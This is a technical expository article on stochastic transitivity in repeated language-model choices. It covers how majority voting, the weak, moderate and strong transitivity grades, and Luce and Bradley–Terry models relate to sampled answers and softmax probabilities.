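# Stochastic transitivity in sampled language-model choices and what majority voting recovers

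## Choice probabilities and the majority relation

Stochastic transitivity is a family of consistency conditions for choosers whose answers vary. Ordinary transitivity requires that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. But people who face the same two options several times do not always pick the same one, so an observer has only the frequencies of their choices. Psychologists and economists have spent some seventy years working out what transitivity should mean for frequencies, and have arrived at conditions of several strengths. Researchers now apply the same theory to large language models, which often give both answers when asked the same either-or question a hundred times.

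One obvious remedy is to take the most frequent answer. This settles any one question, but whether the winners of many such votes are consistent with one another depends on the choice probabilities.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The variation enters when a token is drawn, so the same prompt gives the same probabilities but can give different text (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Do large language models rank moral values?*).

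The probabilities themselves come from raw scores, called logits. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule for a token i with logit u(i) as

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Suppose only two answers, A and B, have any real chance, and A's logit is higher by 1. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the gap counts double and the share rises to 88%; at temperature 2 it falls to 62%. Near zero the model gives the top-scoring answer practically always. In this one-token case the leading answer keeps its lead at every temperature, though longer answers are less simple.

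Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A commercial server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order of addition. Because the batch size depends on how busy the server is, one user's answer can change with other users' traffic.

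A second, avoidable kind of variation arises when a researcher asks the same question twice in one conversation. The model's context, meaning everything it receives as input, then includes the first answer when it produces the second, so the two answers are not independent. A fresh context contains only the question. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) ran their trials one at a time and reset the random seed before each, so that no choice could influence another. Here, a *sample* is one answer from a fresh context, independent of the other answers, so many samples of one question behave like tosses of one biased coin.

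### Choice probability and how to measure it

The *choice probability* p(a,b) is the probability that the model picks a when offered a and b. Experimenters usually force the choice. In *Utility Engineering*, for instance, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two possible states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". When the choice is forced, p(b,a) = 1 − p(a,b).

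The simplest way to estimate p(a,b) is to count repeated choices. Song and Davis-Stober's team asked ten versions of Meta's Llama models to choose between pairs of gambles, each with a stated prize and chance of winning. They presented each pair in both orders under ten random seeds, giving twenty answers per pair for each model and each wording of the question. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate. If the true choice probability is 0.6, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11, so an even split lies within one standard error of the true value.

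The other way to estimate a choice probability skips the sampling. If the model must answer with a single token, say "1" or "2", a researcher can read off the probability of each label before a token is drawn. Getting this first-token probability takes one query, while repeated sampling approaches the same number only slowly. Wasson and colleagues used this method on five models, asking which of two wrongs was morally worse, and rescaled the probabilities of "1" and "2" to sum to one. If "1" has probability 0.54 and "2" has 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens, the rescaled value for "1" is 0.54/0.90 = 0.6.

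Rescaling is harmless when the two labels already hold almost all of the probability. In the five models, they held between 98.4% and 99.99% of the returned probability on average. But when Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investment portfolios, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 placed roughly a quarter of its probability on tokens that were not options. In that case, p(a,b) is the probability of a given that the model names an option, not the overall probability of a.

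When the whole answer is one token and the temperature is 1, counting sampled answers and reading token probabilities measure the same quantity. This no longer holds when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because no single first token holds the choice, and the choice probability depends on every chain of reasoning the model might have produced. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off for this reason, though they acknowledge that models that elaborate first may reach different conclusions. They also left out Anthropic's Claude because reading probabilities requires access that some companies do not give. Buchanan and Foster used both methods, reading logits from seven models with public weights and relying mainly on repeated samples for five private ones.

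The layout of a question affects a model's choice, whichever method a researcher uses. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. An indifferent chooser would split evenly. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters came fairly close, averaging about 58 to 42, while Google's Gemma 4 put practically all its probability on one label. The cause may be the option's position or its letter, and a single ordering cannot separate them. *PageRecall* (2026) reports that its system for answering questions from scientific papers chose option D for 22 of 50 questions and A for only 8, but D was also always the last option. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a preference for "A" across 43 models that persisted when researchers randomised the order of the options, which suggests the letter was the cause.

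So experimenters show each pair in both orders. Suppose the model picks a 90% of the time when a comes first and 30% of the time when a comes second. The average, 0.6, is the natural value for p(a,b). Buchanan and Foster average the log-odds instead, which gives about 0.66. The two values can differ but never fall on opposite sides of one half, because both methods put a ahead exactly when the model picks a in first place more often than it picks b in first place. This correction does not make the layout irrelevant, however. When Wasson and colleagues kept the two orders apart, reversing them changed the model's ranking, or the violations that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models, repeats a conjecture that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top choices. If so, layout most affects the pairs near an even split, where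 a small shift changes the majority.

### Majorities, rankings and cycles

Transitivity is a property of a relation, which either holds between two options or does not, so testing choice probabilities for transitivity requires first converting them into a relation. This is usually done by majority. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) traces the influence of this approach to the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 counted a person as preferring x to y only when the person chose x over y most of the time. Similarly, a stands above b in the *majority relation* when p(a,b) is greater than 1/2. At exactly 1/2, neither stands above the other.

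Regenwetter and colleagues open with a story that shows what can happen next. Jim, a doctoral student, regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places on campus. The alumni centre is a, the business library is b and the coffee shop is c. Out of 30 offers for each pair, the adviser takes a over b 20 times, b over c 20 times, and c over a 20 times. Jim's friend Bob has an adviser who takes a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. Replace the advisers with language models and read the frequencies as exact choice probabilities:

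| Chooser | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | a above b, b above c, c above a |
| Bob's adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | a above b, b above c, a above c |

The majorities in the second row rank a first, b second and c third. Those in the first row form a *majority cycle*, so no option comes first. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that Jim's adviser is not the confused one despite the cycle, because her choices could come from someone whose preferences are transitive on every occasion. A majority cycle is a property of the choice probabilities, and we cannot infer anything about a single answer from it alone.

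If there are no ties, checking every triple of options is enough to determine whether the majority relation has a cycle. Suppose a cycle has four or more options, starting with x₁ above x₂ and x₂ above x₃. If x₃ is above x₁, those three options form a cycle. If x₁ is above x₃, dropping x₂ leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

If all patterns of strict majorities were equally likely, a result with no cycles would be common with three options and rare with seven. Three options have eight possible patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. For seven options, Wasson and colleagues count 2,097,152 patterns, of which 5,040, or 0.24%, are rankings.

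Language models produce cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave models pairs of people and asked which a runaway car should sacrifice. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

### Why a builder wants a ranking

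A majority vote over samples can be useful without any ranking. *PageRecall* asked each multiple-choice question three times with the option texts reordered and took the majority answer. Accuracy on its development questions rose from 0.854 to 0.902, though only two answers changed. Each of those questions stands alone and has a correct answer. If a builder instead uses votes between pairs of options to pick the best of many job candidates, or to order harms by severity, the votes have to be consistent with one another.

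The builder needs an ordinal utility function, which assigns each option a number u such that u(a) is greater than u(b) exactly when a stands above b. When the majorities are transitive and there are no ties, the builder can construct one by giving each option the number of options it stands above. If a stands above b, then by transitivity a also stands above everything b does, as well as b itself, so a's number is larger. For Bob's adviser this gives 2, 1 and 0. For Jim's adviser it gives 1, 1 and 1, and no other assignment works either, because u(a) would have to exceed u(b), u(b) exceed u(c), and u(c) exceed u(a).

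With the cyclic probabilities, any of the three options can win a knockout by majority vote, depending on the order of the questions. If a meets b first, a wins but then loses to c. If b meets c first, b wins but then loses to a. If c meets a first, c wins but then loses to b.

Economists illustrate this problem with the money pump. Suppose the system holds c and someone offers b in exchange for c and one cent. Since b stands above c, the system accepts. It then pays a cent to swap b for a, and another to swap a for c, so it holds c again and is three cents poorer. Buchanan and Foster stress that when a model trades on someone's behalf, that person bears the loss. Voting makes the loss more likely. A system that acts on single samples would accept all three trades in a row with probability (2/3)³, about 30%, whereas one that takes the majority of a great many samples accepts them almost every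 time. The argument assumes that a cent is too little to change any choice and that the system judges each offer with no memory of the last. It also requires something to trade, so the knockout is a better guide to what goes wrong in moral or factual comparisons.

This raises the question of when the majority answers over many samples from one model form a ranking and when they form a cycle. A second question is whether a fitted utility model, which gives each option a score or a spread of scores and derives the choice probabilities from them, reflects a preference the system has or imposes an order that the choices lack. Mazeika and colleagues fitted such a model to choices among 500 described states of the world and concluded that value systems have emerged in current language models, a conclusion that depends on the answer to the second question. Chawla and colleagues think that a single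 set of scores averages over several different orderings.

Neither question requires a view of what goes on inside the model. Song and colleagues say they are not looking for a cognitive process behind the answers, and Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave *as if* their answers came from preference orderings. In this usage, saying that a model "prefers" a to b describes a pattern in its answers. A choice probability cannot support a stronger claim, since very different mechanisms could produce the same number.

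## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose a model picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time. The three grades of stochastic transitivity set different lower limits on how often it must then pick a over c:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity:* p(a,c) is at least 1/2.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity:* p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c).
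- *Strong stochastic transitivity:* p(a,c) is at least the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c).

A set of options satisfies a grade when the condition holds for every three options, whichever of them takes the part of a, b or c. Strong transitivity implies moderate, because a number that reaches the larger of two others also reaches the smaller. Moderate implies weak, because the smaller of the two is itself at least 1/2. The implications do not run the other way:

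| p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 | holds | fails (needs 0.8) | fails (needs 0.9) |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | holds | holds (needs 0.6) | fails (needs 0.9) |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | holds | holds | holds |

In the top row the majorities form a cycle, as they did for Jim's adviser. In the other rows they rank a first, b second and c third, and the grades differ only in how large p(a,c) must be. Bob's adviser, at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, satisfies only the weak grade. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon consider the weak grade too lax as a description of choice, since it lets p(a,c) be as low as 0.51 when p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.95.

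### Weak transitivity and the existence of a utility function

For someone who only wants majority votes to be consistent, the weak grade is the right one. It holds if and only if there is a utility function u such that

u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when p(a,b) ≥ 1/2.

Song and colleagues rely on this equivalence. They call a system rational if some utility function describes its answers, and weak transitivity is one of the two conditions they tested the Llama models for.

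One direction of the proof is short. If such a u exists, and p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2, then u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c), so u(a) ≥ u(c) and p(a,c) is at least 1/2.

For the other direction, suppose weak transitivity holds on a finite set of options. The earlier construction counted the options that each option stands above, and it still works if ties count too. Let u(a) be the number of options that a at least ties, including a itself. If p(a,b) ≥ 1/2, then a at least ties every option that b at least ties, so u(a) ≥ u(b). If b beats a, then u(b) > u(a), because u(b) counts every option that u(a) counts and also b itself.

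When there are ties, weak transitivity requires them to behave like equality, as well as ruling out cycles. Suppose a ties b, b ties c, and the model picks a over c 70% of the time. That is the only strict majority, so there is no cycle. But c ties b and b ties a, so weak transitivity requires p(c,a) to be at least 1/2, and it is 0.3. No utility function fits these choices either, since the two ties would force u(a), u(b) and u(c) to be equal. A builder could still list the options as a, b, c without contradicting any majority. In general, any finite set whose majorities contain no cycle of any length can be put in such an order.

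Ties also mean that checking only for cycles of three can miss a longer cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, while a ties c and b ties d. These four options form a majority cycle, but no three of them do. Weak transitivity still fails within a triple, since c ties a and a beats b, but c loses to b.

An exact tie in the true choice probabilities is unlikely, but ties in the counts are common. When a model's true choice probability is 0.6, twenty answers split ten to ten about 12% of the time. An odd number of answers prevents ties, but then the experimenter cannot show each pair equally often in both orders.

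### What strong transitivity adds

Under strong transitivity, an option that wins a majority against another also does at least as well against every third option. That is, if p(a,b) ≥ 1/2, then p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c) for every c. There are three cases:

1. If p(b,c) is at least 1/2, strong transitivity applies to a, b, c in that order, and p(a,c) is at least p(b,c).
2. If p(b,c) is below 1/2 and p(a,c) is not, then p(a,c) is the larger.
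3. If both are below 1/2, the model usually picks c over a, and picks a over b at least half the time. Strong transitivity applied to c, a, b makes p(c,b) at least p(c,a). Subtracting both from 1 gives p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c).

The converse is also true. Suppose majority winners always do at least as well as the losers against third options, and p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2. Since a does at least as well as b against c, p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c). Since b does at least as well as c against a, p(b,a) ≥ p(c,a), so p(a,c) ≥ p(a,b). Therefore p(a,c) is at least the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c).

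*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses a nearly identical definition, which requires that the options can be listed so that each does at least as well as every later one against any opponent. The two definitions can differ only when there are exact ties. Suppose a ties b, a beats c 70% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time. The list a, b, c meets Shah and colleagues' requirement, but the definition used here rules this case out because it requires tied options to have identical records against every other option.

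This property guarantees that two common methods, ranking options by Borda score and ranking them by majority, give the same order. An option's Borda score is its average probability of winning against the other options. If a beats b, a's probability of winning their direct contest is above 1/2 and b's is below 1/2. Against each third option, a is at least as likely to win as b is, so a's average is higher. If a and b tie, their averages are equal.

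Under moderate transitivity, ranking options by Borda score, or average win rate, can give a different order from ranking them by majority preference. Let p(a,b) = 0.55, p(a,c) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.95. Moderate transitivity holds, since 0.6 exceeds 0.55, and the majorities rank a first. But a's Borda score is 0.575 and b's is 0.70, because b beats c far more reliably than a does. A builder who ranks by Borda score would choose b, although the model picks a over b 55% of the time.

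Tversky and J. Edward Russo showed in 1969, as He and Natenzon state the result, that a chooser satisfies strong stochastic transitivity exactly when p(a,b) depends only on a score for a and a score for b, rising with a's score and falling with b's. The result assumes that no probability is 0 or 1, and it uses a slightly stricter version of the condition, in which p(a,c) exceeds the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c) whenever both are above 1/2. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, give the same result in terms of independence from irrelevant alternatives. For pairs, this means that whether a or b fares better against a third option does not depend on what the third option is. Under strong stochastic transitivity, then, only the options' scores affect choices, and it makes no difference how similar two options are.

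### Paris, Paris plus a dollar, and Rome

A well-known example shows why similarity between options should affect choices. A traveller is offered a trip to Paris, the same trip plus one dollar, and a trip to Rome. The traveller always picks Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, since they differ only by the dollar. Paris and Rome are hard to compare, and the traveller picks each about half the time. Adding a dollar to Paris hardly makes the comparison easier, so the traveller still hesitates between Paris plus a dollar and Rome.

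Let p(Paris+1, Paris) = 1 and p(Paris, Rome) = 0.5. Strong transitivity then requires p(Paris+1, Rome) = 1, so adding one dollar to Paris would turn an even choice between Paris and Rome into a certain one. If p(Paris+1, Rome) is instead 0.51, strong transitivity fails by a wide margin, but moderate transitivity holds.

The value must be above one half, though. If the traveller split evenly between Rome and each Paris trip, even weak transitivity would fail. Paris would tie Rome and Rome would tie Paris+1, so it would require the traveller to pick Paris over Paris+1 at least half the time, but the traveller never does. The example violates strong transitivity alone only if the extra dollar has some effect, however small, on the choice against Rome.

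He and Natenzon trace the idea to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who in 1958 described a consumer equally likely to choose either of two bundles of goods, then supposed that one of them was slightly improved. In 1965, R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes credited a version to the statistician L. J. Savage. In it, a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still hesitates. When offered only the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell. Tversky's 1972 version uses Paris and Rome instead of the bicycles and the pony.

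An extra dollar should break the tie between Paris and Rome if the traveller values the two trips exactly equally. But an even split can also come from difficulty in weighing museums against ruins, which a dollar does not reduce. The traveller's majority choices form a ranking with the trip with the extra dollar at the top, so there is no cycle for a money pump to exploit.

Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model produces this pattern. The chooser picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to its importance, or weight, and discards any option that lacks it. Shared features don't affect the choice, so p(a,b) is the total weight of the features only a has, divided by the total weight of the features only one of the two has. If the features special to Paris have a total weight of 100, those special to Rome 100, and the dollar 1, then the plus-one trip beats the plain trip with probability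 1/(1 + 0) = 1. Paris beats Rome with probability 100/200 = 0.5, and the plus-one trip beats Rome with probability 101/201, or about 0.502.

Several experiments that He and Natenzon collect show the same pattern:

- Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% against the one with a different shape.
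- Soltani, De Martino and Camerer offered 21 students at Caltech two lotteries adjusted so that each student was indifferent between them. The students chose a third lottery 95% of the time over the one it improved on in every respect, but only 78% of the time over the other.
- Lea and Ryan played recorded male calls to female túngara frogs. The frogs chose call B over A 63% of the time, A over C 84%, and B over C 69%.

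All three cases satisfy the moderate grade and fail the strong one. He and Natenzon also quote a 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, which found that the strong grade often fails and the other two usually hold. Shah and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox, which found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny." The findings probably differ because of the options tested. In the rectangle and lottery experiments, two of the three options were close variants of each other. Strong transitivity has fewer chances to fail in a set without such near-duplicates.

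Near-duplicates also distort Borda scores. In the elimination-by-aspects example, Paris and Rome tie, but Rome's Borda score is about 0.50 and Paris's is 0.25, only because Paris is also compared with an improved copy of itself. The same would happen if a model ranked job applications and one applicant's file appeared in two drafts, one with a typo corrected.

### Moderate transitivity and the distance between options

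The moderate grade leaves room for similarity, and He and Natenzon's main theorem shows exactly how much. They consider models of the form

p(a,b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b) ),

where u is a utility function, F is a strictly increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x), and d is a distance between options. A distance is positive for any two different options, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour: d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c). (Mathematicians call this last rule the triangle inequality, but it is separate from the triangle inequality for choice probabilities, which applies to choices drawn from several rankings.) For a given difference in utility, a greater distance brings the choice closer to an even split. Halff proposed this formula in 1976, and He and Natenzon proved that a finite set of choice probabilities fits it if and only if the set satisfies a slightly sharpened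 form of moderate transitivity.

He and Natenzon's sharpened version of moderate transitivity differs from the ordinary one only in how it treats ties. When p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2, it requires p(a,c) either to exceed the smaller of the two or to equal both. Values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 for p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) therefore satisfy it, while 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 satisfy only the ordinary version. They note that no finite amount of data could distinguish the two versions. Strong transitivity implies the sharpened version too, because it requires p(a,c) to be at least the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c). If those two differ, p(a,c) must exceed the smaller, and if they are equal, p(a,c) either equals both or exceeds both.

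It is easy to show that the formula implies the condition. Call the fraction inside F the strength of preference, and suppose that the strengths for a over b and for b over c are both at least zero, with m the smaller. Then

u(a) − u(b) ≥ m × d(a,b) and u(b) − u(c) ≥ m × d(b,c).

Adding these gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ m × (d(a,b) + d(b,c)), and by the detour rule the right-hand side is at least m × d(a,c). The strength for a over c is therefore at least m, so p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c). If the two strengths differ, one of the starting inequalities is strict, and p(a,c) is greater than the smaller of the two probabilities.

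For the converse, He and Natenzon build the distances from the probabilities. They use each option's place in the majority ranking, as a number, for its utility. The distance between two options that do not tie is the gap between their utilities multiplied by a factor that grows as the choice gets closer to an even split. The utility difference divided by the distance is then one over that factor, so it orders the pairs just as the probabilities do. By moderate transitivity, p(a,c) is never closer to even than both p(a,b) and p(b,c), so the factor for a and c is never larger than both of the other two. The factors grow steeply enough that the distance from a to c through b is then always at least as long as the direct distance.

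The triples in the table above show the difference. Suppose F is the logistic function, which converts a strength of preference, read as log-odds, into a probability, and a, b and c have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. For the moderate triple, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the formula gives d(a,b) = 0.46, d(b,c) = 2.47 and d(a,c) = 2.36. These are possible distances, with a and b close together and c far from both. For the weak triple, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55, the distances are 0.46, 0.72 and 9.97. The direct route from a to c is then more than eight times as long as the detour through b, which breaks the detour rule, and no other choice of utilities avoids this. He and Natenzon show that if d doesn't have to obey the detour rule, the formula fits every set of probabilities that satisfies the weak grade.

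The formula has a separate distance for each pair, so it has more adjustable numbers than there are probabilities to fit. A successful fit is therefore evidence only that moderate transitivity holds, and many combinations of utilities and distances will fit equally well. In all of them, u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when p(a,b) ≥ 1/2, and in the Paris example, Paris+1 is always closer to Paris than to Rome. In the lottery and frog experiments, options with smaller distances inferred from the choices are also closer in their measured attributes, such as prize and probability, which suggests that the distances describe something real.

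Under moderate stochastic transitivity with no ties, some pair of neighbours in the ranking is at least as close to even as any other pair. A builder who has taken enough samples for majority voting to settle each neighbouring pair has therefore taken enough for the distant pairs as well. Under the weak grade alone, the best and worst options can be the hardest pair to separate, as when a is chosen over b with probability 0.9, b over c with 0.8, and a over c with only 0.55.

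However, moderate transitivity does not allow answers about one pair to replace answers about another. Shah and colleagues studied how accurately one can estimate a full table of choice probabilities from a single answer per pair. Under strong transitivity, the average squared error of the best method shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of options n grows, but that method takes too much computation to be practical. Under moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumption.

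Suppose the options fall into two groups. Within each group, the higher-ranked option of any pair wins 60% of the time, and every option in the top group beats every option in the bottom group with some probability between 0.75 and 1. Moderate transitivity holds whatever the between-group probabilities are, so knowing some of them does not help to estimate the rest.

### How often random choices pass

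To judge whether a model's consistency is impressive, we need to know how often a chooser with no preferences would appear consistent. Suppose every choice probability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each pair's majority is then equally likely to favor either option. Five options make ten pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of majorities. Of these, 5! = 120 form a ranking, so weak stochastic transitivity holds with probability 120/1,024, or about 12%. For seven options the probability is 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24%, as Wasson and colleagues' count implies.

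The same assumption gives baselines for the other grades. With three options in majority order, p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) can come in six orders of size, all equally likely. The moderate grade excludes the two in which p(a,c) is smallest, and the strong grade allows only the two in which it is largest. He and Natenzon count the orders that moderate transitivity allows as a share of those that weak transitivity allows. They find two thirds for three options, less than a quarter for four and less than one seventeenth for five, and prove that the share falls towards zero as options are added. Multiplying such shares by the probability of the weak grade gives:

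| Options | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 9.2% | 0.83% |
| 5 | 11.7% | under 0.7% | 0.0025% |

For an experiment that reports the share of triples containing a majority cycle, the baseline is 25%, the rate for random majorities. Song and colleagues used sets of five gambles, for which random majorities satisfy weak transitivity about one time in eight.

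These baselines describe one particular kind of randomness, and a model can beat them for uninteresting reasons. A model that always picked the longer of two option texts would satisfy all three grades, provided that no two texts had the same length. Sampling can also make a transitive model look intransitive. A model that is exactly indifferent among five options has a choice probability of 1/2 for every pair, which satisfies even the strong grade. But if an experimenter takes an odd number of answers per pair, each observed majority is equally likely to favor either option, and the majorities will violate weak transitivity about 88% of the time, however many answers the experimenter collects.

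## Luce and Thurstone models and the transitivity each builds in

Choice probabilities generated at random rarely satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the standard forms of the two models that researchers most often fit to paired choices always do. Both models give each option a score and compute p(a,b) from the scores. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 model starts with a rule about choosing from menus, and L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model starts with an account of how a person compares two things. The fitted probabilities from either model are transitive whether or not the chooser's answers are.

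### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom fixes how choice probabilities change when a menu shrinks. Suppose a diner picks soup, salad and pasta with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the kitchen runs out of pasta, soup and salad must keep their ratio of five to three, so their probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. In general, let C be the full set of options, S any menu drawn from it, and P(a | S) the probability of choosing a from S. As Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, sets it out for probabilities that are never 0 or 1, the axiom is

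P(a | S) = P(a | C) / Σ P(b | C),

where the sum runs over every b in S.

Luce's choice axiom gives the ratio form if we define v(a) as P(a | C), where C is the full set of options. The probability of choosing a from any menu is then v(a) divided by the sum of the values on that menu. Conversely, any choice probabilities of this form satisfy the axiom, because removing options changes the sum but not the ratio between the options that remain. The values are unique up to multiplication by a common constant, since v(a)/v(b) must equal the odds of a over b.

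For a menu of two, the ratio form is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a paper that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

p(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

Under Luce's model, odds multiply along a chain. If a chooser picks a over b 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If the odds of b over c are also 4 to 1, the odds of a over c are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The log-odds therefore add, which is why economists call the same formula the logit model and write it with utilities u(a) = log v(a).

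Multiplying the three odds around a triangle makes every v cancel, which gives Luce's product rule:

p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) = p(b,a) p(c,b) p(a,c).

He and Natenzon point out that if each of the three pairs is asked about once, the left side of the equation is the probability that the answers form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the probability that they form a cycle in the other. With odds of 4, 4 and 16, each side equals 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/17, or about 3.8%. Single answers from a Bradley–Terry chooser can therefore form cycles, but both directions are equally likely.

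The product rule is also sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. If v(a) is defined as p(a,r)/p(r,a) for any fixed reference option r, applying the rule to a, b and r gives p(a,b)/p(b,a) = v(a)/v(b).

If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2, then v(a) ≥ v(b) ≥ v(c). Because p(x,y) increases with v(x) and decreases with v(y), v(b) ≥ v(c) gives p(a,c) ≥ p(a,b), and v(a) ≥ v(b) gives p(a,c) ≥ p(b,c). The model therefore satisfies strong transitivity.

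The same argument covers every *Fechnerian model*, in which p(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)) for a single increasing function F. If u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c), the utility gap from a to c is at least as large as the gap from a to b or from b to c, so p(a,c) is at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c). The Bradley–Terry model is the case in which F is the logistic function.

Strong transitivity does not imply the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A is chosen over B with probability 0.8, B over C with 0.8, and A over C with 0.9. These values satisfy strong transitivity, but under Bradley–Terry the first two require the third to be about 0.94. With five options, the model has only four free parameters to fit ten pairwise probabilities, because adding a constant to all five scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. With 500 options, it has 499 parameters for 124,750 probabilities.

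Replacing the logistic function with a better F is not enough either. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars whose fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. A buyer always takes the more economical car when the difference is at least 10, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some randomness. Suppose the buyer takes car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8. Cars 2 and 4 differ by 12, so the buyer always takes car 2.

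In a Fechnerian model, the first two probabilities would make u(1) − u(2) larger than u(3) − u(4), and so u(1) − u(3) larger than u(2) − u(4). The buyer should then choose car 1 over car 3 at least as reliably as car 2 over car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1. The model fails because the buyer uses two attributes and a Fechnerian model can represent only one. Shah and colleagues prove that, for any number of options from four up, some strongly transitive tables are at least a fixed average distance from every Fechnerian model.

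Checking the product rule takes data on all three pairs of a triple. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (2024) notes that real datasets usually lack some menus and some pairs, and it gives conditions for the rule that apply to any collection of menus. For pairs with no zero probabilities, the condition is that the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of observed pairs. If a researcher asks only about a and b, b and c, and c and d, there is no loop, and a Bradley–Terry model fits any nonzero probabilities exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the axiom.

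### Why a softmax output does not make a language model obey Luce

Softmax, the rule that turns a language model's logits u(i) into token probabilities, has Luce's ratio form, with v(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) for token i at temperature τ. Language models might therefore seem to obey Luce's axiom by design.

Language models satisfy Luce's axiom in one narrow sense, with tokens as the options. A fixed prompt gives fixed logits, so if software forbids some tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, the remaining tokens keep the same probability ratios. This happens when a researcher reads the first-token probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them to sum to one.

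In an experiment on preferences, however, the options are gambles, portfolios or moral wrongs, and each pair has its own prompt. The label "A" may stand for a in one prompt and for b in the next, so its logit is not a score that belongs to either option. Let g(a,b) be the logit of the label for a minus the logit of the label for b, in the prompt that offers those two. Then

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(a,b)/τ)).

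Luce's axiom requires g(a,c) = g(a,b) + g(b,c). Softmax does not enforce this equality, because the three gaps come from separate computations on different texts and softmax acts on each one alone. At temperature 1, the gaps g(a,b) = 0.69, g(b,c) = 0.69 and g(a,c) = −0.69 give probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which match the choices of Jim's adviser and form a majority cycle. With suitable gaps, softmax can produce any table of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

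Adding c to a question about a and b also changes the prompt, which changes the logits for a and b, so the odds between them can shift. Luce's choice axiom is a claim about how a network responds to different prompts, so testing it requires measurements across prompts.

Adjusting the temperature cannot repair a violation. It divides every gap by the same number, so gaps that fail to add up at one temperature fail at every temperature. For one-token answers in a fixed layout, temperature also does not affect which grades of stochastic transitivity hold. Each p(a,b) is the same increasing function of its gap, so the probabilities keep their order relative to one another and to 1/2.

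### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

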